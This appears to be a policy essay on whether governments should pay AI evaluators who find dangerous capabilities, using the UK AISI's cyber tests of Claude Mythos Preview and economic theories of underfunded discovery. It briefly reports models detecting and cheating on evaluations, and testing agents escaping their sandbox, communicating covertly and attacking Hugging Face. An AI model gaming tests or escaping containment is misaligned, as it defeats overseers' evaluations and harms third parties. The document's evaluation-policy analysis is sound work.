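# Whether the state should support evaluators who discover dangerous AI capabilities

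## Who looks for dangerous AI capabilities, and who pays them now

Dangerous capability evaluation tests whether AI systems could contribute to severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or helping someone develop a weapon. AI companies, charities, investors and governments all pay for some of this testing. Once one group has shown that a system can carry out a cyberattack, the system's developer, rival developers, governments and anyone who defends a network can act on the finding, and most of them will have paid nothing towards it. Public officials therefore have to consider whether the state should support evaluators, and on what terms.

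An evaluator is a person or body outside a developer's product team that tests what an AI system can do or is disposed to do. This includes a separate safety-testing group inside the company. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual method as giving a system a series of questions or scenarios and analysing the responses. Some tests measure what the system can do, while others look for bad conduct, such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned.

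Much of the skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance on a task so that a test does not understate its ability. A capable model can fail because its developer trained it to refuse, because it lacks a tool, or because it reaches its computing limit before finishing. A patient attacker may get past all of these obstacles. Evaluators therefore ask for versions without safeguards, and OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the company giving cybersecurity and biosafety testers its models both with and without mitigations, to probe the underlying capability. Models also increasingly recognise tests, which is a newer problem. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the non-profit METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models have started to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. Evaluators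 then have to work out how the same model would behave when it does not detect a test.

### One discovery, from test design to report

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that evaluates the most advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April. The report is short and unusually clear, and it is a good example of a discovery.

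The institute had tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023 and had made its tests harder as the models improved. One set of tests consists of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden item. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level tasks in this set; Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. But each task tests one skill in isolation, while a real intrusion requires an attacker to chain dozens of steps across several machines. So AISI had built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with a 32-step attack path from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimated that human professionals would need about 20 hours to finish.

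AISI then gave the model access to the network, explicitly told it to attack, and let it try ten times. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of the ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

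Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, three successes are consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the exact 95% interval). This matters little for the main finding, because a single complete run is enough to show that the model can do it. A negative result would have been much weaker evidence, because by the same calculation a model that failed all ten times could still succeed in up to about 31% of attempts. Establishing that a capability exists therefore costs less than establishing that it doesn't, and an official who funds evaluations will be paying for both kinds of result.

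The model's performance was still rising when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to rise further with more, so the published figure is a lower bound on its performance in the simulation. But the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which concerns industrial control systems. AISI drew little from this failure because the model had got stuck on the ordinary IT portion.

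AISI published the scores, the general shape of the test, these limits, and advice to install security updates, restrict access and keep comprehensive logs. It pointed organisations to the Cyber Essentials scheme of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency for defending networks. The report does not include the commands the model used. AISI also did not say whom it had told before publication, whether Anthropic, the Centre or the owners of vulnerable systems, although the order in which people learn of a finding like this can matter as much as its content.

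The result was soon out of date. In a follow-up, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model and recorded six complete attacks in ten attempts, plus three in ten on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before. The rise from three to six could be chance, but finishing Cooling Tower at all is new information. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Evaluations therefore have to be repeated as models change, and someone has to keep paying for them.

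AISI's testing also gave independent evidence on whether Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have settled that alone, since each had something to sell. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100m to secure critical software, and also sets out the sceptics' case that the company was exaggerating. Hashim's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling such warnings "incredible marketing". Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. AISI's figures confirm that the two performed similarly, at least for GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview on that one network. But this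 is not reassuring, because it means that two companies' models now had the capability.

### Four kinds of evaluator

The developer's own team sees the most, because it gets the model first and can test versions that are never released. But it works for a company that wants to release the model. The size of these teams is hard to establish. The Mint column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* cites an estimate by the data firm Glass.ai, based on LinkedIn profiles and other public material, that 373 people work full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Three of the four companies called the estimate too low, but none of them provided another figure. Only some of those 373 would be testing for dangerous capabilities.

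Non-profit evaluators rely on their reputation for independence. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies how far AI systems can act on their own and whether their developers could lose control of them. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it access to models and free tokens. METR therefore still depends on developers, who can withhold a model before release. Its list of evaluations marks only three as done without company involvement, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) groups METR with Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive their users, and Transluce, a research organisation. These organisations are small; METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while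 the leading developers employ thousands.

Commercial firms sell evaluations of AI models to a range of customers. Vals AI builds tests of whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Its customers include companies choosing which model to buy, and developers cite its scores when they release a model. *Series A* (Krishnan 2026), by the firm's chief executive, announces its first "frontier risk" tests, including one on cybersecurity. Scale AI, better known for supplying training data to developers, also runs evaluations. Gray Swan, a security company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University, appears as a security evaluator in 11 recent system cards (the reports that developers publish alongside a model), according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*. Developers sometimes pay for tests of their own systems. Anthropic, for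 example, is paying Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, to test its safeguards from inside.

The remaining evaluators are state institutes. The UK has AISI, and the United States has CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. A state institute can work closely with the security services and attach official advice to a technical finding, as happened with the Mythos Preview report. It has no investors or product to sell, but it does answer to ministers.

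These categories overlap. AISI tests models itself, and METR lists it as a funder. METR also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the European Union.

### The money

The table gives the main public figures. They measure different things, so nobody should add them up.

| Evaluator | Kind | Sum | Date or period | What the sum is |
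|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | $13.6m | 2024 | Contributions, from its tax filing, as given by CNBC |
| METR | Non-profit | About $71m | Six months to August 2026 | Commitments from donors, as given by METR |
| Vals AI | Commercial | $40m | August 2026 | Investment in return for shares, as given by Krishnan |
| UK AISI | State | £66m a year | Current in 2026 | Public budget |
| CAISSI | State | $10m | Current in 2026 | Public budget |

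The $71m comes from METR's own funding update of 14 August 2026. CNBC compares it with the $13.6m in contributions that METR reported to the Internal Revenue Service for 2024. Donors may pay out the $71m over several years, whereas the $13.6m covers only one, so the comparison doesn't establish that METR's income grew fivefold or more. In October 2024, for example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced that about $17m of a $38m philanthropic grant would support METR's work, which is more than all the contributions in that year's filing. It may be fairer to compare the $71m with what METR thought it could use. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked for about $5m in 2026 for each of three main lines of work, or $15m in all, and donors have since promised more than four times that amount.

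METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to find enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If trained researchers are scarce, a new public grant may raise salaries or move researchers from one evaluator to another before it produces any additional testing.

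The Vals figure also comes from the firm's own statement, which gives a valuation of $400m and names the venture firm a16z as lead investor. CNBC reports the same round. The figure is a poor measure of spending on the search for danger, because Vals has built its business on measuring useful professional work, which has plenty of buyers, and its risk tests are new. The state budgets are rounded, widely circulated figures, and an official should check them against published accounts before relying on them. AISI helps to fund METR, so AISI's budget and METR's income overlap by an unknown amount.

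Even with these caveats, the table shows that the field relies on donations. METR's largest sums came from philanthropists who could have given to something else. METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, which protects its judgement but limits who can fund it.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing (systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision) had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had found an unauthorised way to communicate, and hundreds of them joined the attack, which lasted several days, according to Business Standard. Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta came to light, and UK AISI admitted errors in its own evaluations of Anthropic and OpenAI agents, according to Antena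 3's *Coșmarul AI-ului scăpat de sub control*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. The search for dangerous capabilities can therefore itself go wrong, in government and private evaluations alike. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR says it took no payment for this. Within weeks the same few evaluation organisations had far more to do. Anthropic promised to place outside evaluators within the company and has since given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI made a similar promise. In September six large companies pledged in a voluntary White House accord to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but none of these commitments settled who would pay for the work.

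A state that wants more of this work can get it in four broad ways. It can run evaluations itself, as Britain does through AISI. It can pay others to run them, through a contract like the European AI Office's with METR or through a grant. It can support evaluators without paying them, by brokering access to models, setting standards, sharing results and bringing the parties together, as the US standards agency NIST has done with a consortium that METR belongs to. Or it can compel developers to pay, for instance through a levy that a neutral body spends on evaluators it chooses. Anthropic pays Faculty itself for now, but has said that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reports.

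## Whether the first discoverer is underpaid

An information spillover is the value of a discovery to people who did not pay for it. AISI's report on Mythos Preview had a large one, since any hospital or bank could read it for free and tighten its own network. Taxpayers had paid for that work, but a private evaluator would have had to recover the cost from its private return, meaning the fees, reputation and later grants it gains from a finding. The first discoverer is the evaluator who first establishes that a system has, or lacks, a given dangerous capability. For policy purposes, that evaluator is underpaid when the private return is too small to cover the cost of a search that would be worth that cost to society as a whole.

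A large spillover alone therefore does not justify public money. If the gain in reputation alone is worth the cost of searching, the evaluator will search anyway, and a subsidy would pay for work that would have happened without it.

### Why markets produce too little information

The standard argument comes from Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow defined invention broadly as the production of knowledge, so his argument covers tests of AI models. He expected a market to spend too little on invention because it is risky, because the discoverer can capture only part of the value, and because a piece of information costs the same to produce however many people use it.

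An evaluator can't easily shift the risk to anyone else. Nobody knows what a search will find before paying for it, and an evaluator insured against finding nothing would try less hard to find something. Arrow thought that a large corporation could partly solve this by running many small projects, so that the successes paid for the failures. An evaluator with a few dozen staff can run only a few projects at once, and one expensive search that finds nothing may use up much of its budget for the year.

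Capturing the value of a finding is even harder. Sharing it with one more person costs almost nothing, so once it exists, it is best to give it to everyone for free. But then the discoverer earns nothing and has no financial incentive to look for another. Charging restores the incentive but keeps the finding from people who could have used it. Charging also tends to fail, because the first buyer can copy the information and pass it on.

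A buyer also can't tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he no longer needs to pay. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a popular model can break into a certain kind of payment system, and offers to sell the finding to a bank. To persuade the bank, the evaluator has to reveal roughly what the model can do, which may be most of what the bank wanted to know. Arrow suggested that buyers might judge by the average value of similar information in the past. This would help an evaluator with a long record but do little for a newcomer with an unusual result.

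Arrow's example of a heat-resistant metal applies well to AI evaluations. In it, elaborate tests show that a metal can withstand high temperatures. The tests benefit every manufacturer who uses the metal for that reason, and any inventor who decides to examine chemically related metals. No workable patent law could make all of them pay. Similarly, once one model has completed an attack on a simulated network, evaluators know to try its successors and competitors on the same task. Arrow thought that information was hardest to charge for when it was used this way, as a starting point for more research.

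Evaluators can partly solve this problem in the market by charging for their work rather than for its result. Arrow compared research contracts to professional services, where the client pays for someone's best judgement before anyone knows the outcome. Commercial evaluators already work this way. But clients will pay in advance only for answers they want, and the clients with most at stake in a new model are usually developers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) lists customers, regulators, funders and the media among the other users of evaluation results, and notes that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when they take money from the developers they assess. So the market for evaluation services will mostly cover the questions that developers choose to ask.

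Arrow concluded that the best allocation would require finance from government or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss. Harold Demsetz, an economist then at the University of Chicago, objected in 1969 that this did not follow. *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from the Fraser Institute, explains that Demsetz thought Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal, when the actual choice is between real markets and real governments, whose officials also dislike risk. This is a fair criticism of Arrow's conclusion, although he did discuss how hard it would be for a government to decide how much to spend and to spend it well. It is a weaker objection to his diagnosis, because some searches can still be worth more than they cost and go unfunded. On Demsetz's view, an official has to show that the state would do better at funding them than whoever pays now.

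Much of that money currently comes from donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for independent assessment unpredictable and insufficient. Support for METR seems sufficient, since donors promised over four times what it had asked for. But those promises don't make philanthropic funding predictable or show that less famous evaluators receive enough.

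### Pioneers and imitators

An evaluator finds out that an existing AI system has a dangerous capability, and nobody can patent that sort of fact. *Economic Development as Self-Discovery* (Hausmann and Rodrik, 2002) studies entrepreneurs in a similar position, who find out that they can profitably make a product in their own poor country that other countries have made for years.

The Harvard economists Ricardo Hausmann and Dani Rodrik tried to explain why growth in Latin America had been so disappointing after the market reforms of the 1990s. Part of their answer was that a country has to discover what it is good at producing, and that economic theory is too coarse to help. In 2000 Bangladesh sold the United States $175m of one type of hat, and Pakistan sold less than $1m. Pakistan sold $22m of one type of cotton bedsheet, and Bangladesh sold almost none. The two economies were similar enough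 that nobody could have known which country would make hats until somebody tried.

In their model, an economy has a traditional sector with known costs and a range of modern goods that nobody there has made before. Each modern good has an unknown productivity θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Making one unit takes b/θ workers, so at a wage w it costs bw/θ. Events then unfold in three periods:

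1. An entrepreneur picks a good and hires b workers to set up a firm. The firm produces nothing yet, but the attempt reveals θ.
2. For a time T, the entrepreneur is the only one who can make that good. She produces it if her unit cost is below the world price, and otherwise closes.
3. Everyone learns θ, anyone may enter, and competition removes the profit.

The productivity belongs to the good, whoever makes it, so an imitator gets the same θ without paying to discover it. The pioneer will set up a firm only if the profit she expects during her head start covers the setup cost:

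F(T) × (price − 2bw₂) ≥ bw₁

Here w₁ and w₂ are the wages in the first two periods, and 2bw₂ is the unit cost at the average productivity of one half. F(T) converts a stream of profit lasting for T into today's money. It is zero when T is zero and grows with T, so nobody searches if imitation is immediate.

Once entrepreneurs have tried several goods, the economy can put its modern-sector workers into the best one, so the benefit depends on the highest θ that anyone has found. The expected value of the highest θ after m attempts is m/(m + 1), which is one half after one attempt, two thirds after two, and three quarters after three. Each attempt adds less than the one before, but the whole modern sector keeps the improvement for good. A planner acting for the whole economy would count that lasting gain, while the entrepreneur counts only her own temporary profit. A short head start therefore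 produces too little search, although a very long one produces too much because the monopoly profits attract more entrepreneurs than their discoveries justify.

The head start also causes waste after the discoveries, because it leads the economy to make too many different goods. While it lasts, imitators can't start making the best good and draw workers away from the others, so every good that can cover its costs stays in production, including some that are much worse than the best.

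Hausmann and Rodrik therefore recommend that governments encourage search beforehand and push out unproductive firms afterwards. Ideally the help would reach pioneers and not copycats. A tariff protects both, which brings copycats in sooner. A government loan can be more selective, since the lender can fund only goods that no other domestic firm makes, as Latin American development banks often did. But this discretion invites political influence and corruption, and a borrower who can default has less reason to be careful. Hausmann and Rodrik credit South Korea and Taiwan with cutting off firms that performed badly, and warn that governments that cannot do this are likely to make things worse.

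The evidence for free imitation consists of striking cases. Desh, a Bangladeshi garment firm, sent 130 workers to train with its Korean partner Daewoo, and 115 of them later left to set up their own garment exporters, which often competed with Desh. Bangladesh had only a few garment factories in 1979 but over 700 clothing exporters six years later. In Colombia, a firm called Floramerica began exporting cut flowers in 1969 with an initial investment of $100,000, and by 1990 the country had about 250 flower exporters. But Floramerica's sales had reached $50m a year by 1986, so imitation did not ruin it. Both pioneers also went ahead with their investments, so their cases are weak evidence that pioneers stay away. Hausmann and Rodrik admit that direct evidence is hard to find, because the model's main prediction is about investments that nobody made. An official will have the same trouble counting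 the dangerous capabilities that nobody has tested for.

### The same steps in AI evaluation

| | Hausmann and Rodrik's economy | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | What it costs to make a good locally | Whether a system has a dangerous capability |
| Who pays to find out | The entrepreneur who sets up the first firm | The evaluator who designs the test and does the elicitation |
| Who imitates | Firms that enter once costs are known | Developers, governments, defenders and other evaluators |
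| What the pioneer keeps | Profit until imitators enter | Reputation, later grants, and any methods kept private |
| Too little search | Goods that nobody tries to make | Capabilities for which nobody tests |
| Too much diversification | Weak firms that survive during the head start | Tests that survive after they stop being informative |
| Policy | Support pioneers and let failures close | Fund new searches and retire worn-out tests |

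An evaluator can lengthen its head start by keeping its tasks and elicitation methods to itself. *Would more model evals teams be good?*, a forum post, suggests that this secrecy weakens evaluation as a whole, but that evaluators who share their techniques may lose their advantage over competitors. The post is tentative about this trade-off, because AI developers also compete and still publish a good deal of research.

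When an evaluator keeps a finding about a dangerous capability exclusive in order to profit from it, people who could have used it to protect themselves go without. A long head start with hats or flowers does no such harm. (Some findings are also dangerous to publish, which is a separate reason for delay.) Exclusive rights would therefore be a bad way to raise the evaluator's return, and money would be better. Shavell and van Ypersele show in *Rewards versus Intellectual Property Rights* that state rewards can encourage innovation without creating a monopoly, though the state needs a lot of information to set them correctly.

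The diversification failure applies least well to evaluators. Hausmann and Rodrik's economy needs only its best modern good, so making a worse one is a waste. But evidence about cyberattacks is no substitute for evidence about biological weapons, so an official has no reason to want evaluators to specialise in a single risk. The official can, however, stop funding a test that is no longer informative and still fund work on the same risk. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a test question as most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the leading models. A question that every model passes or every model fails does not distinguish between them. Tests therefore become less informative as models improve, and writing hard replacements takes scarce experts.

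### When a subsidy changes the outcome

Let C be the cost of a search and q the chance that it produces a finding. Let R be the private return from a finding, and S its value to society as a whole. Ignoring null results for now, a subsidy can help when

qR < C < qS

If qR is below C, the evaluator expects to lose money and will not search without a subsidy, even if qS is above C and the expected benefit to society therefore exceeds the cost of the search. The smallest subsidy that changes the evaluator's decision is C − qR.

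In an invented example, a search costs £2m and has a 20% chance of producing a finding worth £3m to the evaluator and £30m to society. The evaluator's expected return is 0.2 × £3m = £0.6m, far below the cost, so it does not search. The expected value to society is 0.2 × £30m = £6m, three times the cost. The smallest subsidy that would cover the evaluator's expected loss is £2m − £0.6m = £1.4m.

That figure assumes the evaluator cares only about its average return. Even with the £1.4m, the evaluator in this invented case puts in £0.6m of its own money, with an 80% chance of losing it and a 20% chance of coming out £2.4m ahead. An organisation that could make this bet every month might accept it, but a small one that can make it only once a year may well refuse, as Arrow's point about risk would suggest. The state would then have to offer more.

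Esposito and Zhang apply the same reasoning to producers of AI benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. In their model, a producer captures only a share α of the social value and invests until α times the extra value equals the extra cost. Whenever α is below 1, investment falls short of the social optimum. This result follows almost immediately from the assumption, so it does not show how large the gap is. The paper's data, from the expert-labour platform micro1, concern the premium that expert evaluators command and do not measure α.

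An evaluator who captures less than the full value doesn't necessarily need a subsidy. A single search either happens or doesn't, whereas some other producers can invest a little more or a little less. In the invented example α is 0.1, but if the evaluator could keep one third of the £30m, or £10m, the search would break even and no public money would be necessary. The official therefore has to ask whether evaluators capture enough to cover their costs.

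### Searches that find nothing

A search that finds nothing can still spare other evaluators the same work and show a government which defences are less urgent. The condition above assigns no value to these null results, although four out of five searches in the invented example end in one. If a null result is worth n to the evaluator and N to society, the private expected return becomes qR + (1 − q)n and the social one becomes qS + (1 − q)N. The gap between them widens whenever N is larger than n.

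The underpayment is probably larger for most careful searches, since a null result earns little attention. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that alarming capability results play well with the media, and that a model that misbehaves 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does so 50% of the time. This is an opinion piece that offers no count of press coverage, but the incentive is plausible. It would steer evaluators towards searches that might find something dramatic.

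Developers are the exception. Some will pay for a null result because it helps them release a model. But a client who hopes for a null result has no reason to reward a very thorough search, so this demand only partly fills the gap and may fund weak tests.

The value of a null result depends on how hard the evaluator tried, because too few attempts or poor elicitation can miss a capability. Other evaluators who distrust the result will repeat the search, so it saves them no work, and if they trust it wrongly, N may even be negative. A null result also covers only the version tested, as Mythos Preview's later success on Cooling Tower showed. So a funder who wants null results that others can rely on should expect to pay for extensive elicitation and a full record of it.

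Hausmann and Rodrik's advice to let failures close is harder to apply to evaluators. A firm that cannot make hats cheaply has failed, but an evaluator who searches properly and finds nothing has done the job. A funder who cut off that evaluator would teach the others to find something alarming. An evaluator has failed if the test would have missed the capability had it been there. A funder could check for this by giving the evaluator a model known to have the capability and seeing whether the test detects it.

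### Avoided harm and missing profits

Other parts of the comparison fail more seriously. When hundreds of firms follow a pioneer into garments, their profits show that the discovery was valuable. When an evaluator's warning prevents an attack, nobody can tell which attack it prevented, and few people will pay afterwards for the prevention of a harm they never saw. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. This difference between garments and warnings strengthens the claim that evaluators are underpaid, but it also makes S very hard to estimate. An official who cannot observe S can justify almost any subsidy by assuming that S is large.

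A finding also prevents harm only if someone acts on it by delaying a launch, restricting access or repairing a network. Otherwise it has almost no social value. Leicht complains that developers publish worrying results and then release the model anyway. He was writing around the time of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and Anthropic's $100m effort to secure critical software suggests that some developers now respond more. But the case for the subsidy still depends on such responses, which the evaluator cannot ensure alone.

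Some of the benefit comes back to the developer as profit. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on a developer's AI model and bear safety-related costs. A safer model saves these firms money, so the developer can charge more for access and has a financial reason to invest in safety. This weakens the case for subsidising searches for faults that hurt paying customers. The incentive does much less to protect outsiders, such as a hospital attacked by someone using a model the hospital never bought.

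Beneficiaries might also pool their money without the state paying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI safety research as prone to market failure because it has large spillovers and fixed upfront costs. It suggests that compulsory insurance through a joint or mutual insurer could make insurers or developers share the cost of what is essentially a public good. Even then, the insurer would have little reason to fund speculative work unrelated to its existing policies.

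### Access, and the wish not to know

An evaluator usually needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer may not want to know the result. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that organisations which evaluate their own systems have a commercial incentive to deploy them. In interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), which studied a wider set of harms, one person from a for-profit company described developers as hesitant to highlight risks. Dave and colleagues point out that some developers have also tied release decisions to capability thresholds. Such a developer can put off an expensive decision by testing less thoroughly.

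This reluctance varies with the kind of finding. Leicht notes that a frightening capability result can make a developer look good, because it implies a powerful product. Evidence that the safeguards don't work has no such benefit, so developers are probably least welcoming to evaluators who look for it.

The access problem gives the official more reason to believe that too little search happens, but less reason to believe that money would fix it. A subsidy reduces the evaluator's cost, but without access q may fall close to zero, and then no affordable subsidy produces a finding. Money is much more likely to be the limiting factor for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

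*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, a polemical essay, treats the developer's privileged position as the real problem. It argues that outside evaluation leaves the public with the burden of showing that a system is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. If the law put the burden on developers, they would have to commission most of these searches themselves, and much of the argument for a subsidy would disappear. That may well be the better rule. But Demsetz's criticism of Arrow applies here too, because until a government adopts that rule, an official has to compare the subsidy with the arrangements that exist.

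### Picking the pioneer, and racing to be one

A development bank could check whether another domestic firm already made a product. A funder of evaluations can check what others have published, but it may not see confidential work inside developers or security services, and it cannot know which of several teams will succeed first. It therefore has to pay for searches, most of which will produce no finding. In the invented example each £1.4m buys a one-in-five chance, so a finding costs the state £7m on average. That is still far below £30m. The difficulty weakens the case for reserving money for first discoverers, and leaves the case for funding searches largely as it was. (A prize for success would avoid having to choose in advance, but would leave the evaluator with all the risk.)

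Coming second is also more useful here than in the garment trade, because a second evaluator who gets the same result by a different method gives some assurance that the first result was not an accident of the test. Arrow recommended starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information accumulates, which works only if the teams can see one another's results. His approach seems a better guide for evaluation than a strict rule against supporting imitators.

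But competition to be first can also produce too much search. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes a case in which learning something early is very profitable for one person but worthless to the group as a whole. People with identical holdings trade claims to next year's corn, some of which pay out only if the harvest is good and others only if it is bad. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell his bad-harvest claims before they become worthless and buy more good-harvest claims. In the paper's example, this raises his consumption next year from 200 units to 333. If everyone learned the news at once, prices would change but nobody would eat more corn, because the harvest would be the same size. Any money spent on learning the news early is therefore wasted from the group's point of view. When people can also change what they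 produce, early public news has social value, but the private reward for learning it secretly is still too large.

Hirshleifer distinguished foreknowledge, which is information that time would have revealed anyway, from discovery, which uncovers something that would otherwise stay hidden. Findings about dangerous capabilities have features of both. A capability is hidden until someone draws it out, but one of a popular model's many users, possibly an attacker, may eventually stumble on it. If a rival evaluator would have published the same finding three weeks later, the first discoverer has given society three weeks of warning and may still collect nearly all the credit. The official should then set S at the value of those three weeks, which could be large if defenders use them to repair their systems and very small otherwise.

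Even so, a race attracts too many evaluators only if the reward is large. Suppose, in the invented example, that several evaluators search independently, each at a cost of £2m and with a 20% chance of success. The first search adds £6m in expected social value. The second adds £4.8m, because it matters only if the first fails. The fifth adds about £2.5m and the sixth slightly less than £2m, so five searches are worth having. If the evaluators are equally likely to get the credit, a sixth would join only if a finding brought its discoverer more than about £16m, and in the example it brings £3m. If instead all the evaluators would find or miss the same things, even a second search would be a waste, but a second evaluator would join only if a finding brought its discoverer more than £20m.

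Racing therefore weakens the case for a subsidy only where the credit for being first is very valuable. Such high value is most plausible for results that make headlines, such as a new model's first complete cyberattack, and least plausible for retests and null results. A flat subsidy for every kind of evaluation could easily draw more teams into the famous cyber tests before it paid for even one more retest of an older model.

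## Estimating how large the gap is

Even if officials accept that findings spill over, they still have to judge how large the spillover is and how many worthwhile searches go undone. Economists have answered part of this question for export pioneers by using customs records, which cover firms that gave up as well as those that succeeded.

### Exporters who went first

Hausmann and Rodrik illustrated free imitation with famous successes, which can't show how often a pioneer has no imitators. Wagner and Zahler (2011) measured this in *New exports from emerging markets*, using more than 10 million Chilean customs transactions. They counted a product as new if Chile had not exported it between 1990 and 1994 and at least one firm then exported $10,000 worth or more between 1995 and 2006, which gave them 295 new products. Firms that exported a product in its first year were pioneers, and firms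 that started later were followers.

Some of the results support the theory. Another firm followed in 26% of cases when the pioneer gave up after one season, and in more than 40% when the pioneer carried on. Followers also did better. Pioneers started with quantities about 40% smaller than followers of the same product (a marginally significant result), and among firms with at least three seasons' experience, pioneers exported roughly a tenth as much as followers. For example, Nippon Meat Packers, which knew a lot about frozen meat and the Asian market but little about cattle, began exporting frozen beef tongue from Chile in 1999 and was alone for four years. Then the established beef processors arrived, and the country's largest meat packer eventually overtook it. A column from the Economic Research Forum, based on customs data that include Egypt and Jordan, also reports that first movers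 do worse than late movers, mainly because they sell smaller quantities.

Other results count against it. Fewer than 30% of the new Chilean products had any follower. Even among pioneers that kept exporting for five seasons or more, over half stayed alone. One of them, Fosfoquim, was the only producer of a certain phosphorus compound in South America, so nobody was in a position to copy it and it presumably kept the whole benefit of its discovery. Most of the other products simply failed. (A failure might still have saved a second firm from trying, which a count of followers would miss.)

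It is also unclear how much the followers learned from the pioneers, because both might have reacted to the same public news, such as a rising world price. Wagner and Zahler checked for this and found no clear difference between the prices that pioneers and followers received on entry. They also found that a randomly chosen exporter's survival did not predict entry as the pioneer's survival did. This is reasonable evidence of learning, but the journal version, also titled *New exports from emerging markets* (Wagner Brizzi 2015), concedes that the pattern would also fit if entering early costs large exporters more.

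The larger problem for an official is that a small pioneer may still be adequately paid. Wagner and Zahler had no data on profits, and three lone pioneers they studied more closely said they had easily recovered their investment. Some Chilean pioneers may also have had help. Agosin and Retamal (2020), in *A Model of Diversification and Growth in Open Developing Economies*, describe government incentives as essential to the rise of industries such as salmon, wine and fruit. If the firms in the customs data received similar help, their willingness to go first is weak evidence of what an unaided market would do.

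### Does the threat of imitation put pioneers off?

Klinger and Lederman, in *Diversification, Innovation, and Imitation of the Global Technological Frontier*, tested directly whether the threat of imitation deters firms from trying new products. They reasoned that more firms should try new products when exporting becomes more profitable, but less so in countries where imitators can enter easily and take the profit. They found 3,089 new exports across 73 countries between 1997 and 2002, and measured barriers to entry by the cost and delay of starting a firm, enforcing a contract and hiring workers. Higher returns had a negligible effect on the number of new exports where barriers were low, but a much larger and statistically significant effect where barriers were moderate or high.

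This is what the theory predicts, but the test is indirect. Countries where it is hard to start a firm differ from other countries in many ways, and the data on barriers come from a single year after the period studied. Barriers also had no direct effect on the number of discoveries. The finding has weakened across versions of the work. Klinger and Lederman's *Discovery and development* (2004) reported that lower barriers went with fewer discoveries. Their *Export Discoveries, Diversification and Barriers to Entry* (2010) held that barriers mattered within a given industry but might not affect a country's total number of discoveries. In the 2011 version, the deterrent effect shrank once the analysis allowed a discovery in one industry to prompt discoveries in another. None of the versions estimates how much a government should spend.

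New exports may also matter less than the theory suggests. In the same World Bank volume, Brenton and Newfarmer found that new products accounted for only 1% of the growth in exports from 99 developing countries between 1995 and 2004. Nine years is a short time for a new industry to grow, so this probably understates their importance. But Brenton and Newfarmer also point out that poorer countries start exporting new products fairly often and then fail to keep exporting them, which a subsidy for discovery alone would not fix.

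### When somebody searches anyway

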